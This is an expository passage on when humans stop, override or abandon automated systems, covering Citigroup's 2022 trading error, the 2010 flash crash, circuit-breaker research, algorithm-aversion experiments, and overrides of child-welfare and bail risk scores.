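A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed with one click, without scrolling down. Another box then showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

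| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The warnings were accurate, but there were about two for every share in the basket, so the length of the list depended on the number of shares as well as the size of the error. Most flagged an order for a single share as too large, in dollars or relative to the share's normal trading. Only one concerned the value of the whole basket, where the mistake lay. Because of the missing data, that warning showed only that the system could not find the figure.

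The last pop-up contained a single, easy-to-see number about 3,400 times as large as the trader intended. The trader may have already checked the size and considered this pop-up a formality, but the notices don't establish this. The PRA blames the design, because traders could easily click through the pop-ups.

Rules such as the hard blocks, the algorithm's entry checks and the automatic suspensions stopped about 94% of the mistaken basket. A hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident altogether. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had none.

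Another rule was too lax. The algorithm suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the limit still reflected the conditions of March 2020, and the algorithm suspended only eight orders.

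The staff assigned to monitor trading did worse. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. An incident in 2018 had already exposed part of the problem. The PRA notes that staff then worked through alerts one after another because the software did not rank them by order size.

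Meanwhile, a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, which was a very vivid cue. The covering desk noticed the fall, telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the reason, but the cause was an order on its own monitoring system.

The trader found the mistake about ten minutes after the selling began. A risk screen that should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. This cue was much less vivid than the fall in the market, but it showed the difference between what the system was doing and what the trader had asked for. The trader went back to the order, saw the error, and cancelled it after several attempts, which took about three more minutes. The loss was limited to $48 million only because the algorithm had spread the sales over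 the whole day.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes. The company had made a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

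The program's designers used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but volume was a poor guide that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program sold faster as volume rose, even though real buyers were disappearing. By 2:45, standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

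At 2:45:28, a rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had designed the rule to interrupt cascades, in which each price drop sets off more selling. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes, according to testimony by the exchange's owner, CME Group.

This stop looks well judged, and CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. A single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, because buyers might have returned at that price anyway. Testing this with a replay, as Google did for its cars, would require simulating thousands of traders reacting to one another. But the mutual fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the rest by 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. That the market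 recovered during this selling suggests that the immediate hazard was a shortage of buyers, which a short pause can relieve.

In individual shares, many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their own systems to pause when prices moved beyond a set limit, so that staff could assess the situation before restarting. The systems paused at about 2:45, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them.

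The firms told the regulators they had considered whether the price moves came from faulty data, and whether exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm holding only one side of a deal. They also considered their losses, their risk limits, and whether their computers could handle so many orders. Because prices were falling across many kinds of securities at once, a number of firms feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware".

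Some trading firms offered worse prices or traded less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Those that switched to manual trading could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few buyers left, some sell orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. Other shares sold for $100,000 because buy orders met similar placeholder offers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Prices had mostly returned to normal by 3:00 p.m., after firms had had time to check their data and systems.

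These firms faced a real danger of trading on bad data or being left with half of a cancelled deal, and prices falling everywhere at once are some evidence of a disaster. The fact that no cataclysmic event had occurred therefore doesn't show that they stopped because of an alarming cue and should have kept trading. A firm could be right to stop for its own sake and still add to the harm to everyone else. The four outcomes of a stop decision are defined as if one party bears the consequences, but here the firm avoided one hazard while its customers and other investors faced another.

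The firms' pauses also happened together, because similar systems responded to the same falling prices. Other market-makers can fill the gap if one stops needlessly, but nobody is left to do so when many stop on the same cue. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) describes a similar problem among exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange briefly slowed trading in some shares while other venues stayed open, and the orders diverted to those venues added to the pressure on them. The SEC then introduced pauses for individual shares that applied on all markets at once.

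### Why a price move is an ambiguous cue

At Citigroup and in the flash crash, the most striking cue was a large price move. Such a move may be a response to news, in which case trading should usually continue so that prices can adjust, or it may result from an error in an order or a program. The size of the move does little to distinguish the two, since either can produce a 5% fall.

Errors of this kind happened repeatedly. At the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), Senator Carl Levin said that a former senior Nasdaq executive had told of crashes in single shares happening about five times a week. In June 2010, shares in Diebold, a large Ohio company, suddenly dropped from about $28 to $18 and then recovered. The exchanges attributed such episodes to glitches in trading programs.

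Other cues are better than price at showing whether news or an error caused a price move: whether there are still buyers near the current price, whether related securities are moving too, and whether a firm's orders match its instructions. These cues are less dramatic than a plunging price. Most automatic halts still use the price because it is available immediately and is not open to dispute.

### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

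A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when a price moves by a set amount. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in a day. The exchanges wanted to give investors time to gather information instead of trading in panic. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

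Because traders know the rule, they may hurry to trade when a halt approaches and so bring it on. Economists call this the magnet effect. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) credits the finance researcher Avanidhar Subrahmanyam with the pioneering model of 1994.

In Subrahmanyam's mechanism, the prospect of a trading halt can push prices further down even without bad news. A fund that must raise cash by tomorrow might plan to sell its shares gradually over the afternoon, because selling slowly gets a better price. If the market falls close to the threshold, a halt could leave the fund stuck with the shares, so it sells immediately at a worse price. Others who have to trade also bring their orders forward, and the bunched orders push the price towards the threshold.

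A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the index is 1% above the level that triggers a halt, and its moves over the next hour follow a random walk with a standard deviation of 1%. The chance of a halt within the hour is about 32%. If hurried selling pushes the index down by 0.3%, the chance rises to 48%. If the rush also increases the standard deviation to 1.3%, the chance rises to 59%, nearly double the original, without any new information about the companies.

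Hui Chen of MIT and three co-authors later built an equilibrium model, in which the price settles where investors are willing to hold all the shares. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* explains that investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, whatever news arrives. Shares are therefore riskier to own just before a halt, and fewer people want them. The price has to fall until investors are willing to hold them, which brings the threshold closer and makes a halt even more likely.

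Chen's team compared this model market with an identical one that had no circuit breaker. The breaker generally lowered prices and, near the threshold, made them more volatile and more prone to sharp falls. In this account, investors sell because a halt really would harm them, not because they panic.

The researchers then looked at trading in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a circuit-breaker threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. The rise in volatility also accelerated close to the threshold. But a market near its threshold has just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to come with bad news and volatile prices whether or not there is a circuit breaker. The acceleration is harder to explain this way, although it does not rule this explanation out.

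European data suggest the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 volatility interruptions, which are short automatic pauses in trading a single security, on two major European trading venues. Trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility gradually declined as the price approached the threshold for a pause, and falling prices even began to reverse. A magnet effect would have made traders more aggressive just before each pause.

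Clapham's sample also included thresholds that the venue did not disclose. Traders can't rush to trade before a limit is reached if they don't know where it is, so a magnet effect should appear at disclosed thresholds and be weaker or absent at undisclosed ones. Clapham found no magnet effect at either kind. This comparison comes closer than the American data to changing the cue without changing the danger, though venues that hide their limits may differ in other ways.

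The two sets of results may both be right. A pause of a few minutes in one share does a trader little harm, while a halt across the whole market leaves traders nowhere to sell and may last until the next day, so they should have more reason to rush to sell before it. This is hard to test because market-wide halts are rare. The US breaker was triggered once between 1988 and the start of 2020. Sifat and Mohamad describe the evidence as inconsistent and note that many early studies used daily prices, which are too coarse to show a last-minute rush.

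China is the usual example of a market-wide circuit breaker going wrong. In January 2016, after a turbulent year, its regulators introduced one with a threshold of 5%. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and they quickly abolished it. A magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, could explain this, but so could a threshold that was too low. Chinese shares normally move more than American ones, so a 5% fall was weaker evidence in China that something had gone wrong. Two halts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

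The US breaker then halted the market four times within ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Chen found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and told Vereckey that trading would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, all four were false stops, because the extreme price moves reflected a real shock to the economy rather than market dysfunction. But nobody observed the same days without halts, and the pauses may have helped in ways that can't be seen in trading data from before them. Chen would prefer that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

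### Rules against discretion

If a known threshold can cause a rush to trade, an exchange could let an official decide when to halt trading. Subrahmanyam examined this choice in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995). One argument for discretion, based on his 1994 model, is that traders can't rush to beat a halt they can't predict. An official can also find out why a price has moved. If a company has announced terrible results, for instance, the fall is no reason to stop trading.

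The opposing argument draws on the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who argued in 1977 that governments often do better by committing to a rule than by choosing whatever seems best at each moment, because people anticipate those choices. By the same reasoning, discretion over trading halts removes the magnet effect only if officials are hard to predict. If traders learn that an official always gives in during a frightening fall, they will sell before the decision, just as they would before a fixed threshold is reached. The official may also be responding to how frightening the fall is.

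Clapham's results weaken the first argument for discretion, at least for short pauses, because hiding the threshold brings little benefit if traders do not rush towards a visible one. A better reason to involve people is that they can tell news from error, but doing this takes time. Nobody at the Chicago exchange could have investigated the E-Mini's fall and called a halt in the 15 seconds it took the price to drop its last 1.7%. People at Citigroup had several minutes but looked in the wrong place.

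Discretionary halts and price limits are hard to compare by what happens after each. Officials choose when to call a discretionary halt, often because a company is about to publish important news, while a price limit applies whatever caused the price to move. Calmer trading after a discretionary halt may therefore be due to the circumstances rather than to the official's judgement.

In 1992, Ananth Madhavan proposed an automatic trigger based on recent trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices, which widens when trading becomes difficult. These measures are closer to the hazard than price is. Instead of closing the market, the exchange would collect orders for a while and then execute them together at a single price. Traders would still get information about what others would pay, which they would have to guess during a complete halt.

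Automatic halts can harm a market even on days when nothing triggers them. Sifat and Mohamad cite Fong's 1996 argument that informed traders may watch prices less closely if they know a halt will alert them to trouble. With fewer of them watching, ordinary trading becomes thinner, and a mistaken order can move the price further before anyone corrects it.

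## Abandoning a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err

When a driver takes the wheel or an exchange halts trading, it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Forecasting experiments avoid this problem because the researchers already know the outcomes and can compare the algorithm's forecasts with the ones people used instead. If people drop the algorithm and their own forecasts are worse, they have made a false stop.

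In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. By "algorithm" they mean any evidence-based formula or rule. They suspected that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants.

### Betting against a better forecaster

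In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of several real past applicants and forecast the applicant's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Participants then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten applicants. They earned $1 for each of those forecasts that was within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile.

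Before choosing, three randomly assigned groups went through 15 practice applicants and learned the true results. One group saw the model's forecasts, one made their own, and one did both. A fourth group had no practice.

Another study used a different task with 1,036 people online. They ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, with up to ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people who chose the model:

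| Forecasts seen in practice | Admissions task | Airline task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's forecasts reduced the share of participants who chose it by 40 percentage points in the admissions task and 14 in the airline task. Seeing their own forecasts made no significant difference, although these were worse than the model's. The pattern was the same in a smaller airline study with 410 people, and in a study where 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the aversion appeared under three payment rules.

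In the admissions task, participants' paid forecasts were off by 26.6 percentiles on average and the model's by 22.1, so relying on themselves instead of the model cost them about a fifth of the bonus they could have expected. In the airline task, they were off by 8.3 ranks and the model by 4.3, which cost them about two fifths. Test drivers lost little by taking over needlessly, but participants who rejected the model had to replace its forecast with a human one that was, on average, less accurate.

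In the admissions task, only 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than they did, so the other 29 had some reason to prefer their own forecasts. In the airline task, 230 of 255 saw the model do better. In both tasks, even people who had seen the model outperform them were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline study because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Jung and Seiter repeated it in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, according to *Replication report resources*.

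The model was better than people in all five studies, so the experiments measure only how people wrongly abandon a good model. They can't show how often people would keep using a bad model, or whether they would drop it any faster than a good one.

### Why the model's errors count for more

After choosing, participants in the admissions task estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last row shows the actual rates, worked out from the bonuses:

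| Forecasts seen in practice | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
| Their own | 48% | 27% |
| The model's | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who had not seen the model perform greatly overrated it. Seeing it err brought people's estimates of it closer to the truth, so losing some confidence in it was reasonable. But those who saw only the model's forecasts still overrated themselves, because they could not know that missing by 22 percentiles was good for this task.

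This can't explain the choices of people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own. On average, they estimated that the model was right more often than they were, and they reported about equal confidence in the two, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people with equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. They seemed to want the model to be clearly better before they would rely on it.

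One possible reason is that single errors are easier to remember than an average, as Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability would suggest. If so, giving people the totals should help, but it did not help much in an earlier experiment with students, reported in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001). Participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each, decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, and then saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Participants then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who learned that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their own answers.

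Nearly a quarter of participants said they trusted the detector less than themselves. The way they encountered its errors may have contributed. A wrong answer was obvious if the soldier was easy to see, and a correct answer could look like another mistake if the viewer had missed the soldier.

People may also forgive human errors because they expect humans to learn from them. Dietvorst's participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduces this aversion. In the admissions task, however, expecting people to learn was no reason to prefer them, because participants received no feedback during the ten paid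 forecasts. (These experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, which can discuss their own mistakes and so may seem more able to learn.)

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another explanation, which Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed later. They suggest that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one. If someone's disappointment grows with the square root of the error, for example, a forecaster who is always off by 4 causes a disappointment of 2 each time. A forecaster who is perfect half the time and off by 9 the other half causes an average disappointment of only 1.5. This person will choose the second forecaster, even though its average error is larger, at 4.5.

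This explanation works only if people think the human is more likely to be nearly perfect. In the large airline study, participants believed the opposite. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to get about 16 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 9. Even participants who thought the model more likely to be perfect chose it less often if they had seen it perform (55%, against 63% of those who had not).

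Knowing why an aid might err also changes how people react to its errors. In three more studies with the camouflaged soldier, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003, *The role of trust in automation reliance*) found that students initially considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. That explanation made them rely on the aid more, even when the aid did not warrant their trust.

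### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tried giving people a little control over the algorithm. In a laboratory study, 288 people forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test and could use a model that they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

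People were more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. In an online study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. The model's typical error was 17.5 percentiles, so adjustments of up to 2 could barely change its accuracy, but the option to make them reduced the share of people who rejected the model from 53% to 32%.

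In those two studies, people had only been told about the model's errors. In a third, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, learned how far off they were, and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in each condition kept using the model in some form. Those who had been allowed to adjust it were more willing to use it unchanged afterwards (30%, against 12% of the others).

Forecasts were also more accurate when adjustments were tightly limited than when they were unrestricted. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted the forecasts freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own. People chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

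Letting people make small adjustments to forecasts can also make them more willing to use a poor forecaster. In a supplementary experiment, researchers offered 2,014 people forecasts from either an algorithm or a non-expert past participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69% and use of the amateur's from 21% to 41%. If the same happens when people supervise AI systems, letting them make small corrections could reduce false stops but also make them slower to abandon a system that is dangerous.

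### When people prefer the algorithm

In that supplementary experiment, people heard that the algorithm and the other person were each off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people couldn't adjust the forecasts, they were still more than twice as likely to accept the algorithm's as the other person's. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported a similar preference in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people revised their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

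These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion, since most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform. Seeing the algorithm make errors seems to matter most, but it also matters whether people are comparing it with themselves or with someone else. In the admissions task, people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although seeing it err made them less willing in both cases.

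The order in which people see the advice may also matter. In a version of the soldier experiment reported by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2001, viewers saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They were more likely to go along with its wrong answers than to reject its right ones, whether it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They erred with probability 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Viewers in this version made more missed stops than false ones, while those who saw the detector's answer second mostly abandoned a better forecaster.

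### Repeated decisions

Dietvorst's participants each made one choice that they couldn't change, with at most $10 at stake. Supervisors usually have more flexibility. A judge can reject one risk score and accept the next, and someone using a coding agent can interrupt it, check its work and let it continue.

More practice seems to reduce algorithm aversion. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), people forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Their own intuitive forecasts were usually much less accurate. With feedback after every round, they got better at judging their own ability and became less averse to the algorithm. This fits the admissions task, where people kept overrating themselves.

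An older experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, which Dzindolet and colleagues describe, came closer to live supervision. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems manually or automatically, and switch at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally. Some participants preferred manual control and others automatic, but they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. The failures happened under both kinds of control, so abandoning the automation would not have prevented them.

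## Child-protection workers and judges overriding risk scores

Child-protection workers and judges often receive a computer's estimate of risk and then make their own decision. An override is a decision against the system's recommendation, and it affects only the case at hand. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remain free to depart from them.

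The safeguard works only if people override wrong scores more often than right ones. Researchers used a computer fault in Pennsylvania and the rotation of judges in a busy bail court to check whether they do.

### A hidden fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers either "screen in" a report, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates from county records each child's chance of later being placed outside the home and chance of being reported again. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it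 out.

Some of these scores were wrong. A glitch in the live database queries returned zeros for information that was actually on file, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. Nothing on the screen indicated a problem. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the inputs afterwards and compared the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have displayed. Most were equal or close, but some errors were large enough to add or remove a flag. (A few differences arose because the file itself changed later, for example when investigators identified a different adult as the perpetrator.)

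Workers overrode 34% of all flags, and 43% of the mistaken ones, by declining to screen in the report. This corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.25, where d′ measures how well workers told wrong flags from right ones.

Workers did much better when the glitch made a score too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest, a d′ of roughly 0.8. These investigations were usually worthwhile. More than half of the screened-in families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the other families in that score range.

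Besides the score, the workers could use what they heard on the call and the county's record system, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not display its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying them could have exposed the glitch, but could just as plausibly have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

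This is good evidence that people can correct for a silent fault, but they may have done so without noticing the fault. A worker who ignored the score and read the file would also have screened in more of the underestimated families, because the zeros distorted scores most for families with a lot on record. Workers did not ignore the tool completely. The share of flag-qualifying reports they screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the share for all reports stayed near 45%. But *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which call screeners had little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. That distrust may have protected some children from the glitch.

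In a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared reports with the same correct score, accounting for the worker, month and type of allegation. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, though the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from no effect to a fourfold increase. They describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, in which people follow a recommendation despite available evidence against it. Some workers may also have complied with flags they did not believe because they needed a supervisor's approval.

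People do not always choose the more cautious option when a recommendation is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports. Randomly chosen teams could see a risk score, which they were supposed to open only after an initial discussion. They accepted a score without question when it matched their own view, and otherwise looked for reasons why it was wrong, such as too much weight on the family's past or on alcohol. Only two decisions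 changed because of a score, both from screening out the report to further action, and the scores had no significant association with the decisions.

Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound, because the score did not use the new allegation. Others were guesses, such as expecting parents' criminal records to raise the score when the model had no access to those records. A team that explains away every score it disagrees with will override many wrong scores, but also some correct ones.

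### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested for a new crime, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

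To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rates are equal, the comparison doesn't penalize a judge for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm, and any difference reflects how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones.

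Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because some of the people it would have released were in jail. No records can show whether those people would have missed court or committed a crime if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all of those people would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

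Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to narrow this range. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so few of their defendants' outcomes were missing. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They fitted a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if everyone below the cutoff had been released. For all defendants, the estimate was 14.7%.

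By this method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (with a standard error of 6 percentage points) and the rest did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point.

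They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This claim is less secure. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct when released, the rate for those who were jailed would have been only about 9%, lower than for those the judges released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and adding one point raises the jailed defendants' rate to about 15%, nearly the same as for released ones.

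### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, had similar experience and political affiliations, and used the algorithm's inputs, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight to more informative warnings from pretrial officers, such as that a defendant threatened somebody's safety. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better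 ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modeled British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few cues. If judges also use only a few cues, which ones they choose may matter a great deal.

The two groups of judges are only roughly defined, because estimates for individual judges are noisy. Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as weaker if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and put everyone else in the better group. Still, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. There is also evidence that better judges pick out more relevant information, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI,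 calls it suggestive because the number of judges is small.

### A violent crime and a defendant's face

The same bail records approximate the half of the two-way test in which only the vividness changes. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The arrest provides almost no information about the next, unrelated defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet the judge's release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth.

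The algorithm had recommended releasing most of the extra people detained. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among the people judges still released did not detectably fall, though that estimate is imprecise.

Release rates fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and rose by 0.2 points among the better judges, and the rise was not statistically significant. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so if the two are independent, the difference between them falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

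Angelova and colleagues suggest that the violent case comes easily to mind and makes other defendants seem more dangerous, as Tversky and Kahneman's account of availability predicts. Fear of blame could have a similar effect. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake when a recommendation supported their decision. A violent crime by someone on release may make them expect more blame. Judges would then detain people they would previously have released, even if they didn't think those people were any more dangerous. However, this does not readily explain why the reaction was so much stronger for non-white defendants.

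A defendant's appearance is a quieter cue, but it also seems to affect detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an algorithm to predict from a police photograph alone whether a judge would jail the person. They then had software alter photographs to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention, and asked people to describe what had changed. People mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked and how wide or heavy the face was. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall, and the rate varied as follows:

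| Groups compared | Difference in detention rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Quarters with the highest and lowest predicted detention, from the photograph | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| People arrested for violent and non-violent crimes | 4.8 |

Responding to faces could help judges predict crime if appearance indicated risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by measuring how strongly detention rose with a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest. By that measure, risk would explain the whole link between photographs and detention only if the rearrest rate rose by 1.14 points for each one-point increase in the chance of detention predicted from the photograph. Among released defendants it rose by 0.61 points, so risk could account for only about half of the link.

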